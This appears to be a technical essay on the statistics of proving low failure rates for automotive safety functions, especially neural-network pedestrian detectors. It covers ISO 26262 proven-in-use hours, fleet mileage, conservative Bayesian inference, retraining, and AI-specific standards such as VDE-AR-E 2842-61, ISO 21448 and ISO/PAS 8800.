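The 3/n rule works for hours as it does for images. To claim with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, its developers need 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation by a single car. For any number of failures f, the required hours are

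T = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / (2λ)

where λ is the rate they want to claim, C is the confidence level, and χ² is a value from the chi-squared distribution, which statistical tables list. Schlummer (2012), in *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, a dissertation on field records in the car industry, works the formula out for several confidence levels. Scaled to a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, his results are:

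| Confidence | Hours with no failure | Hours with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 90% | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 95% | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁸ |
| 99% | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁸ |

### Proven in use

Part 8 of ISO 26262 applies this formula in its proven-in-use argument, which lets a component's good field record replace some development evidence. The component can be a whole system, a chip, a program or an algorithm. An incident counts against the component if the manufacturer could observe it, the component caused it, and it had the potential to violate a safety goal.

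Schlummer takes the following limits from the 2010 draft of the standard. The last column adds the hours that 95% confidence would require.

| ASIL | Limit on incidents per hour | Incident-free hours required (70%) | Hours at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's blog post, confirms that the 2018 edition still uses a confidence level of 70% and gets the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷. Schlummer notes that engineers usually work with 90%, 95% or 99%. At 70%, a component whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of completing the required hours without an incident, compared with 5% at 95%. The ASIL D limit compensates for this because it is a tenth of the customary 10⁻⁸ target for random hardware failures.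 At 95% confidence, 1.2 × 10⁹ hours without an incident support a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still below that target.

A component that has had no incidents but has not yet reached these hours can qualify provisionally under a limit three times as high. By the same formula, ASIL D would then require about 4 × 10⁸ hours. According to Schlummer, the draft gives no reason for the factor of three.

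The formula assumes a constant rate, and Schlummer objects that complex electronics often fail more early in life. He would rather use the field data in manufacturers' warranty databases to determine how the rate actually changes over time. A network's failure rate also changes, but with the weather and the light rather than with wear. A pedestrian detector that enters service in April could collect 100 million hours without a failure before its first dark, wet November. Part 8 also requires the manufacturer to observe each specimen over at least a year of operation, which is useful for a network because it covers every season.

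ISO 26262 comes closest to giving software a failure rate in its proven-in-use argument. Analog Devices points out that IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics to show that a component has few enough systematic faults, whereas ISO 26262 uses it to show that the combined rate of random and systematic failures is low enough. Developers can therefore claim a failure rate for a program under Part 8 once enough cars have used it, which they could never do under Part 6.

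### The hours in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines each SIL for continuous operation by a band of failure rates, and each band is ten times stricter than the one before. Its table of required hours uses the strict end of each band and 95% confidence. Braband and Schäbe quote hours only for SIL 1 and SIL 4, taken from an earlier paper.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours in IEC 61508 | Hours in Braband and Schäbe |
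|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

From SIL 1 to SIL 4 the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000, but Braband and Schäbe raise the required hours only by a factor of 100. Their SIL 1 figure matches the strict end of its band and their SIL 4 figure the lenient end. They do not explain the difference. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes ten times the hours they give for SIL 4. In their experience even their SIL 4 figure was too high to be practical, so they analyse the model instead.

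One reason to choose the strict end, Analog Devices suggests, is that a safety function usually consists of several components, and limiting one component to a tenth of the band leaves room for the others. The pedestrian network shares its safety goal with a camera, a processor and brakes, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long such tests would take for aircraft. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10⁷ hours. If a flight control system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that such systems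 are too expensive to test more than about ten copies.

A million cars that each use a function for an hour a day would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in 27 years. That is too long to wait, but such a fleet could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Butler and Finelli's test benches could not. However, the hours accumulate only after the manufacturer has sold the cars, so they cannot support the decision to release the function.

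Extrapolating from earlier repairs may not save developers enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed bugs from six programs one at a time and measured the failure probability after each repair. In one program, the probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 after six repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the level needed for the ten-hour flight, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. To reach that level, developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that testers running ten inputs per second would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

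A team that retrains a network every few weeks and plots its falling error rate faces the same problem. The curve may help the team plan its work, but the errors that matter most at 10⁻⁸ are ones the team has not yet seen. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar objection to forecasts based on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. It accepts these forecasts for planning but rejects them as direct evidence of safety.

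Testing faster than real time does not remove the limit either. A computer can run the pedestrian network on a year of video in much less than a year, but recording that video still takes a year of driving. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does when people have to label images.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could by itself give enough confidence. A short Bayesian calculation shows how slowly confidence grows. Suppose that an engineer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the next s hours will also pass without one is

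t / (t + s)

A fleet that has run for 300 million hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as relatively modest.

### Fatal crashes and driverless mileage

The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. It uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

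A company would need about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. That is 18 times as far, because about 43 deaths would occur on the way at the improved rate, and telling two similar rates apart takes many miles.

These figures cover the whole car and count only deaths. At 25 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is 27 times the usual ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸. The two are not directly comparable, since many violations of a safety goal kill nobody. But a company that matched human drivers on deaths would still be far from showing that its pedestrian network met an ASIL D limit.

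Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, and had simulated more than 10 billion. The following table gives the largest death rate that a fleet could rule out at 95% confidence if it had driven a given distance without a death:

| Miles without a death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Upper bound per mile | Compared with the human rate |
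|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 times |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 times |
| 275 million | 3.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | equal |
| 1 billion | 10.9 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 times |

A fleet that drove 100 million miles without a death could still be nearly three times as deadly as human drivers. A single death would not prove much either, because human drivers cause about one over the same distance.

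Less severe crashes are far more common, so the same mileage provides much stronger evidence about their rate. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles on the streets in question, they would have 100 over 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had 20 over the same distance, the 95% upper bound on its expected number would be 29, so its rate would almost certainly be less than a third of the human one. Waymo's claim about injury crashes involving pedestrians is of this kind. Mileage of this order can support such a claim, provided that the human figure comes from similar streets and counts the same events. A national average would include motorways and country roads, and would miss minor collisions that people do not report.

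The injury rate may be a poor guide to the death rate, because the two may not fall together. A driverless car never gets drunk or tired, which removes some of the worst crashes that human drivers cause, but it may have a rare failure of its own at high speed. Only data on deaths, or on near misses that engineers can reliably connect with deaths, would show how the death rate changes.

The crash rate also measures the whole system, including the lidar, radar, planning software and remote assistants. A low rate does not show how often the pedestrian network was wrong, because other parts may have made up for its errors. The rate is therefore good evidence about whether to allow the car on the road, but weak evidence about whether to put the same network in a cheaper car with only a camera.

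### What counts as a clean hour

All these calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. Analog Devices lists several reasons field records can be inaccurate. Redundancy can hide a failure, owners do not report trivial ones, and software glitches often disappear before a workshop can reproduce them. Manufacturers may also count the time a part sat in a warehouse as operating time.

The problem is worse for the pedestrian network than for a brake controller, because if the network misses a person who stays on the pavement, nothing happens and nobody complains. A fleet could drive 300 million hours without a reported incident while its network missed thousands of people. That record might be good evidence about collisions, but it would not support a claim about missed pedestrians.

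False alarms are also hard to identify, because when a car brakes and no collision follows, either the braking prevented one or there was never any danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. When it intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on their model of how other people would have behaved.

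Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only that four decisions were wrong. They find that an assessor using such a log can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to be cautious. Manufacturers who plan to rely on field data therefore need to record the type of each failure, the software version and the driving conditions from the start, since they cannot add these details afterwards.

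### A fleet whose network keeps changing

Suppose a million cars each use the pedestrian function for an hour a day. The fleet reaches 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. If the function has had no dangerous failure by then, the manufacturer can claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence.

Now suppose that the manufacturer retrains the network and replaces it every 60 days. Each version collects only 6 × 10⁷ hours, and its 95% bound is

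3 / (6 × 10⁷) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

which is five times the target. The manufacturer obtains even this bound only on the day it withdraws the version.

The hours of five successive versions would again total 3 × 10⁸, but the resulting bound applies to their average failure rate. That average could be 10⁻⁸ if four versions were almost perfect and the fifth had a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The record would also contain no direct evidence about the sixth version, now in the cars.

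The standards treat a retrained network as a new component. Schlummer reports that under Part 8, a change to calibration data counts as a change to the component if it could affect a safety goal. Calibration data are the numbers that adapt a program to a particular car, and a network's weights closely resemble them. A manufacturer may keep the old record if it can prove that a change does not affect safety, but retraining can shift every weight and so change any output. Morikawa and Matsubara read the rules as requiring exactly the same program file and the same processor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A network that changes every 60 days could not qualify in any case, because no version would reach the minimum of a year in service.

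Fleet data is much more useful for detecting a bad version than for proving that a version is good. If retraining raised the rate to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the million cars would have about one dangerous failure a day, and the manufacturer could withdraw the version within the week. To limit the harm, it can release each version to a few thousand cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which the size of each stage depends on the amount of failure-free operation so far.

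Although the hours driven count only for the old version, developers can also reuse recordings from those hours to test new versions. If the cars stored 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and the developers kept them out of training, they can run each new version on the same recordings to measure how often it detects the person. This works less well for testing the whole car, because a version that brakes earlier would have changed what the camera saw next. Nor can anyone store and label 300 million hours of video, so the recordings can support a bound on the failure rate per encounter but not the full hourly target.

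### Why hardware parts escape this burden

A new brake controller enters production without 300 million hours of operation, although its hardware may have to meet the same 10⁻⁸ target. This is possible because the manufacturer adds up the failure rates of standard parts that have already been used in many other products.

Suppose a million cars each contain 500 capacitors of one type and drive 400 hours a year. Together, the capacitors accumulate 2 × 10¹¹ capacitor hours annually. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence takes 3 × 10⁹ capacitor hours, which they reach in less than a week. The next manufacturer to use the same capacitor at a similar temperature and voltage can reuse this failure rate.

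Schlummer describes how the process industry shares such data. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology, has a database covering about 40,000 protective devices at some 40 companies. NAMUR publishes failure rates for whole groups of devices, and members that use a listed device do not need to prove the device's reliability again. If all 40,000 devices ran continuously, they would accumulate 3.5 × 10⁸ operating hours in a year.

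Engineers can pool operating hours from many capacitors because one capacitor ages much like another. Two pedestrian-detection networks from different companies have different weights and may fail on entirely different people. Even successive versions from the same team don't share a failure rate that a handbook could list. The team could still pool its experience with the training process. After 20 versions, it would know how much the measured error rate tends to vary from one version to the next, though only for error rates high enough for its tests to measure.

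The comparison also favours the hardware approach less than it first appears to. The sum of failure rates leaves out design bugs, so no one requires 300 million hours to show that a new processor's design is correct, even though a mistake in it would be repeated in every car. A network's errors are repeated in the same way, so requiring a measured rate of 10⁻⁸ for them holds the network to a stricter standard than Part 5 sets for the chip's design.

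### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. Nobody can justify such a distribution in detail, and the details have a large effect on the result when a test shows no failures.

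Conservative Bayesian inference is a way round this problem. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and elsewhere first applied it to systems such as nuclear protection, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method searches all the prior distributions that fit them for the one that gives the worst result. In the basic version, the assessor has a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε. (A further assumption sets a lowest possible rate, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.)

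Suppose that the car then drives n miles without a failure, and the company wants to claim a rate below p. The worst case puts the whole probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and solving for the distance gives approximately

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take p as the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and set the goal a hundred times lower. They calculate the distance for a strong belief and a weak one, and the formula supplies the other rows:

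| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With an even prior, the required distance is almost the same as the 275 million miles in the RAND study. The more confident the assessor is beforehand, the less driving is needed, and an assessor who is already 95% sure needs none. This follows from the method, but it shows how much the result depends on the prior belief.

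By the same formula, the fleet that changes its network every 60 days would collect almost enough data on each version if the prior confidence were 90%. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, it would need about 7.5 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, and a version in service for 60 days would reach a confidence of 94%. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the fleet would need 5.2 × 10⁸ hours, which would take well over a year.

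The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety channel could provide it, backing up the learned parts without using machine learning itself, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. They would estimate the confidence from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable for a monitor that stops the car. It is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a pedestrian-detection network without such a backup causes less than one dangerous failure in 10¹⁰ hours, when its developers can see errors in their own test results.

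The method also requires a great deal of driving once failures occur. Even with the strong prior belief, it takes about 79 billion miles to support the claim of a 20% improvement after 43 deaths, compared with 5 billion in the RAND study. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

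### Carrying evidence to the next version

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much of a record survives an update. They add a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim. The new version then needs these further miles:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
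|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the new version needs more than a quarter as much driving as the original test. At 80%, it needs more driving than the old version did from the start. This is because the assessor strongly believed that the old version reached the engineering goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

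If the old version's record becomes extremely long, the driving required of the new version eventually increases again. After so many clean miles, the old version was almost certainly excellent, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the new version is excellent too, and only miles with the new version can remove that doubt. This counterintuitive result follows from always assuming the worst prior that fits. An assessor with separate evidence about the new version could add it and avoid the effect.

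Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, include a belief that the new context is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, a car that has driven through winter continues into summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. They then assess the modest claim that it fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in that claim is 84.4% without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

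The winter scenarios thus replace about 120 summer ones, roughly one for every eight. More winter scenarios would add little, because the benefit levels off at a value set by the prior beliefs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes, the main concern for a retrained network, for later work.

Weather statistics can support the belief that conditions have become easier after a change of season, but after retraining, the developers would need evidence that their updates rarely make things worse. Suppose their evidence is that none of their last 20 updates increased the rate of dangerous failures. At 95% confidence, the chance that an update does so could still be as high as 14%. To support the 99% in the table, they would need about 300 such updates, which would take 50 years at one every 60 days. They would also have to measure the failure rate after each update at the level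 in question to know that none of the 300 made it worse.

Daniels and Tudor object to the method's assumption that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad, who work within the method, concede that this is at best an approximation because a car's successive decisions are connected. They cite work that estimates how much the results change if the assumption is wrong. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a prior that is cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for another. For example, a prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may give an optimistic forecast of the average failure rate.

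The method is practical for less demanding claims. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites, where a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles might be enough. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would be needed, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule. A manufacturer can repeat either test for every new version.

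### Process evidence in place of hours

Under the software approach, a developer of ASIL D software applies the methods in Part 6 and does not have to show a minimum number of failure-free hours before release. The amount of testing depends on the program's structure, not on a target failure rate.

One argument for this approach is that very low failure rates cannot be measured. According to a NASA page curated by Butler, a reliability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ is beyond measurement, so engineers must develop life-critical systems in the most rigorous way available, which is formal methods. This is a sound reason for rigour, but it does not show that a rigorous process achieves that reliability, because no one can measure whether it does.

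For conventional software, experience gives the substitution some support. Littlewood and Strigini cite estimates of between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour in service for systems developed in this way. These rates are still above 10⁻⁹, but they make it plausible that disciplined development leads to rare failures. It is also clear how it could do so, since a reviewer can recognise a fault in the code and a programmer can remove it without disturbing the rest.

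Neither support carries over well to a trained network. A reviewer cannot read its weights, and there is no comparable record of networks that followed a strict process and then failed only once in 10⁸ hours. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 test encounters, its failure rate is nowhere near that level, however carefully the team followed the process. Contrary to the NASA page, Zhao and colleagues expect evidence from operation to become more important, because machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance.

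Evidence about the development process still affects how much testing a network needs. Documented data collection, label checks and separate tests for each driving condition can raise an assessor's confidence before the network drives its first mile. In the conservative Bayesian calculation, raising that confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the required distance by about 400 million miles. To justify such an increase, engineers would need to know how often networks developed through a similar process performed well in service. They could start collecting this information by recording, for every released version, the performance predicted from the process evidence and the fleet's actual performance.

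## Standards that treat learned components as neither software nor hardware

Neither the software rules nor the hardware rules of ISO 26262 fit a trained network well, so some engineers have written separate rules for learned components. A group in Germany did this by explicitly declaring artificial intelligence a third kind of technology. Other committees have kept the older rules and added documents on learned components or on errors that occur when nothing has broken.

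### A third kind of technology

The fullest statement of the German position is *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020), a white paper from fortiss, a research institute mostly owned by the state of Bavaria. Putzer and Wozniak admit that developing a network partly resembles developing software. They compare choosing a learning algorithm to choosing a programming language, and deciding how many layers to use to designing a software architecture.

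The resemblance ends when developers implement the design. A programmer writes each unit of code to meet requirements assigned to it, whereas a network learns from data that are the only specification of what it should do. Developers therefore cannot trace a requirement to a part of the network, and they need different tools and skills. Putzer told the trade magazine medizin technik that engineers have standards for designing hardware and software but still find it hard to design artificial intelligence in a way that is provably correct.

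These reasons concern how people build a network, so they support a separate development standard. They do not show that the finished network fails in a third way, because a frozen network repeats its errors like any other program. Chips and programs also have separate development standards, even though a design bug in either is a systematic fault.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers and committees now separate AI from other technology too sharply. They work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon. They point out that any automated vehicle, with or without a neural network, meets situations its developers did not foresee. For example, a radar system with hand-written rules also has to cope with a new kind of scooter. They regard a smaller set of problems as specific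 to AI, such as checking whether the training data cover the possible inputs and explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

This objection is weaker against Putzer and Wozniak than against a standard that deals only with AI. They add a design stage for the whole "solution", which includes the user and the surroundings, because they think most hazards arise when a system enters its environment. Engineers do this work before choosing between a network and ordinary code.

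### The blueprint

The stages below that one are system design and then component development. Putzer and Wozniak keep existing rules, such as Parts 5 and 6 of ISO 26262, for hardware and software components, and add a branch for AI.

Putzer and Wozniak want a template process, which they call a blueprint, for each type of AI, because a single process would not suit this whole branch. They compare a network that learns from labelled images with STRIPS, a method that plans actions by manipulating symbols, and find that the two have almost nothing in common. Each blueprint can have its own phases, but all must accept the same inputs and deliver the same outputs so that they fit into the rest of the project.

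The inputs are the requirements for the component and a Trustworthiness Performance Level, a grade of how well the component must meet them. "Trustworthiness" here covers safety, security, privacy, usability and any other properties the project selects. The outputs are the finished component and a value for its "uncertainty confidence indicator" (UCI).

Putzer and Wozniak sketch a blueprint for networks that learn from labelled examples. A team building the pedestrian network would prepare the data, design the network, train it and adjust the training settings. It would then check the training, validate the network and verify the complete function before installing it in the car. The team would use one set of images to train the weights, a second to help decide when to stop training, and a third, unused until then, for the later checks.

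The blueprint's input, a grade, works much like an ASIL. Its output, an indicator, resembles the failure rate that a hardware team reports for a chip. The indicator has no counterpart in Part 6, where a software team delivers its program with evidence that it applied the required methods. This third category therefore takes its process mainly from software and its result from hardware.

Whether the indicator can serve as a failure rate depends on what it measures. Putzer and Wozniak say that it indicates the trustworthiness achieved through the "methods, metrics and measures used". That description could fit either a score for how carefully the team worked or a measured error rate. A good score for care would not guarantee a low error rate, since a careful team may still produce a network that misses one pedestrian in 100. The white paper leaves the definition to later publications.

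### VDE-AR-E 2842-61

The white paper contributed to VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a voluntary national application rule from the German electrical engineering association VDE. Its first part, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021), sets out terms and a lifecycle modelled on IEC 61508.

By September 2023 the rule had six parts and almost 600 pages, according to VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). The parts cover terms, management, three levels of design, and the period after release. Ralph Welge, who co-chaired the working group with Putzer, said when the rule was completed that there were still "gaps on verification methods" and that research was needed to fill them. This is a serious gap for a network with a safety task, because a blueprint can prescribe a verification phase without specifying which test would be sufficient. VDE released the current English text of Part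 5, which covers individual technologies, in July 2025, according to its *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025).

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommends the rule in an earlier review, *Why VDE-AR-E 2842-61 Trustworthy AI Systems doesn't just apply to development*, but finds it academic and imprecise in places. One section of the rule repeats almost the same sentence as an objective, a task and an activity. Key terms such as "risk" and "hazard" were undefined at the time, and the committee had postponed a seventh part on how to apply the rule. The review also explains that the rule is not a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer that follows it does not gain the presumption that its product meets European law. Putzer contributed to the review, so it is not hostile to the rule.

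The rule applies to systems that pursue a goal without human control and adapt to the situation. The Johner Institute says this definition excludes software that only detects cancer in a scan. On the same reading, a pedestrian detector would not be such a system on its own, but it would be an AI component of a car that brakes or steers by itself.

### Lambda AI and a measurable indicator

In 2019, before the white paper, Putzer proposed a number for AI called "λ_AI". Braband and Schäbe found it similar to a hazard rate but lacking a concise definition.

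A usable definition of λ_AI would have to specify what counts as a failure, whether to count failures per input or per hour, which operational profile applies, and the statistical confidence level of the estimate. In the earlier example of a million test images, counting encounters instead of images was enough to change the hourly bound by a factor of more than 30,000, and a team could have reported either result as its λ_AI. The UCI, as Putzer and Wozniak describe it, leaves the same choices open.

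A method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) comes closest to settling them. Rasmus Adler of the institute presented it together with the VDE rule in his talk *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* (Adler, 2022), but did not call its result a UCI. The title likens a measure of AI quality to the narrow gaps between body panels that are a sign of good workmanship in German cars.

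The method places an "uncertainty wrapper" around a network. The wrapper leaves the network's answer unchanged but adds an estimate of the probability that it is wrong. In Adler's illustration, the network gives the answer 1 and the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 32% at a confidence of 95%. This estimate covers three sources of error:

- the limits of the trained model itself
- poor input, which the wrapper can recognise from signals such as a rain sensor
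- use outside the conditions that the developers had in mind, which it can recognise from signals such as the car's position

With invented figures, suppose that the pedestrian network gave 20 wrong answers on 2,000 independent test images from rainy nights. The 95% upper bound on its error probability there is about 1.45%. Suppose also that the wrapper sees a 1% chance that the car has left the conditions covered by the tests. If it cautiously treats every answer outside those conditions as wrong, the uncertainty is

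0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.024

or 2.4%. On clear days, the network might have made only one error in 10,000 images, for a bound of about 0.05%. The wrapper would still report slightly more than 1%, nearly all of it from the doubt about the conditions. To support a very small failure probability, developers would therefore need to be almost certain that the car is still where their tests apply.

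A wrapper can estimate reliability even when the network detects nothing, whereas the network's own confidence score depends on a detection. If the wrapper uses the rain sensor, it can report that "no pedestrian" is a less reliable answer in rain than in dry weather. But it gives the same estimate for every image taken in the same conditions, so the estimate cannot show which of those answers are wrong.

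The wrapper produces a new value for each input while the car is driving, whereas a blueprint has to deliver a single value with the finished component. Developers could obtain that single value by averaging the wrapper's estimates over the operational profile. The result would be a cautious estimate of the failure probability per input, the quantity that supporters of the hardware approach want to measure. If the UCI took this form, the third kind of technology would have a failure rate.

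Such a definition is still only a candidate. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 offers common terms and an overview of ways to quantify uncertainty. Fraunhofer IESE recommends it, noting that some uncertainty in a trained model's output is usually unavoidable. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project to make the uncertainty of AI systems measurable and to standardise the methods in a planned international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223. The need for this project suggests that the indicator from 2020 does not yet have an accepted definition.

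### ISO 21448 and errors without a fault

ISO 21448 deals with cars that behave dangerously even though every part works and the software does what its developers designed it to do. It covers conventional systems as well as neural networks, so it applies to a program that cannot recognise lane markings under snow, whether that program is hand-written or trained.

The standard attributes such hazards to two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers required, such as never requiring the pedestrian network to detect people lying on the road. A performance insufficiency means that the requirement is right but the system doesn't perform well enough to meet it. Either can stay hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. If the network detects dark clothing poorly on wet roads, the triggering condition might be a pedestrian in a black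 coat crossing in the rain in front of oncoming headlights.

This description puts the chance in the right place for a frozen network, because the weakness is permanent and only the arrival of the condition is uncertain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one encounter in 1,000 involves a black coat in the rain and that the network detects the pedestrian too late in 20% of these. The condition then contributes

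0.001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

late detections per encounter. If better training data reduce the 20% to 2%, the contribution falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The developers have a cause to work on and a rate that shows whether the work succeeded.

ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria where ISO 26262 uses ASILs, according to *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. An acceptance criterion is a limit on how much risk is tolerable. A validation target is a value developers can check to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a number of hours of driving without a certain event.

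Take a car that sometimes brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there. Suppose that the manufacturer accepts at most one injury from this in 10⁷ hours, and that one needless braking in 100 leads to an injury because another car is following too closely. The car may then brake needlessly at most once in 10⁵ hours. By the 3/n rule, a suitable validation target would be

3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours

of driving without a needless hard braking. Testing the injury rate directly would take 100 times as long.

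Under ISO 26262, the same shortcut would count some probabilities twice. Here the criterion concerns injuries, so developers may use those probabilities once to work back from injuries to an event they can observe. But they need good evidence for the figure of one in 100. If the true share is one in 20, the 300,000 hours support an injury rate five times the one the manufacturer accepted.

ISO 21448 covers unknown scenarios as well as known ones because any list of triggering conditions that developers compile will be incomplete. It also accommodates residual errors, which Part 6 of ISO 26262 does not, without classifying them as random hardware failures.

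### ISO/PAS 8800

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The standard covers components that meet its definition of an AI model. Nolte and colleagues quote the central condition, that the model produces its result "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They prefer this to the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which they consider so broad that it could cover a complex program with hand-written rules. Adler makes a similar complaint about the general ISO vocabulary for AI, since every technical system produces outputs of some kind. Randomness is not part of the narrower definition. A network qualifies because people did not write down everything it does, and it would still qualify if it never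 made an error.

Scholz and colleagues illustrate the document with a network that replaces a hardware part. To control an electric motor, a computer must know the angle of the rotor, the part that turns. A physical sensor usually measures this angle. Their system does without the sensor at higher speeds and uses a network to estimate the sine and cosine of the angle from the motor's currents and voltages. They tried it on a test motor running at 6,000 revolutions per minute, a setup they say does not represent a full automotive system.

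The old sensor had a failure rate that engineers could include in the hardware sum. If that rate was a hypothetical 50 FIT, removing the sensor lowers the sum by 50 FIT, and the network adds nothing because the processor that runs it is already counted. The design therefore looks safer under the rules of Part 5 even if the network sometimes gives a wrong angle, since the calculation does not include such errors.

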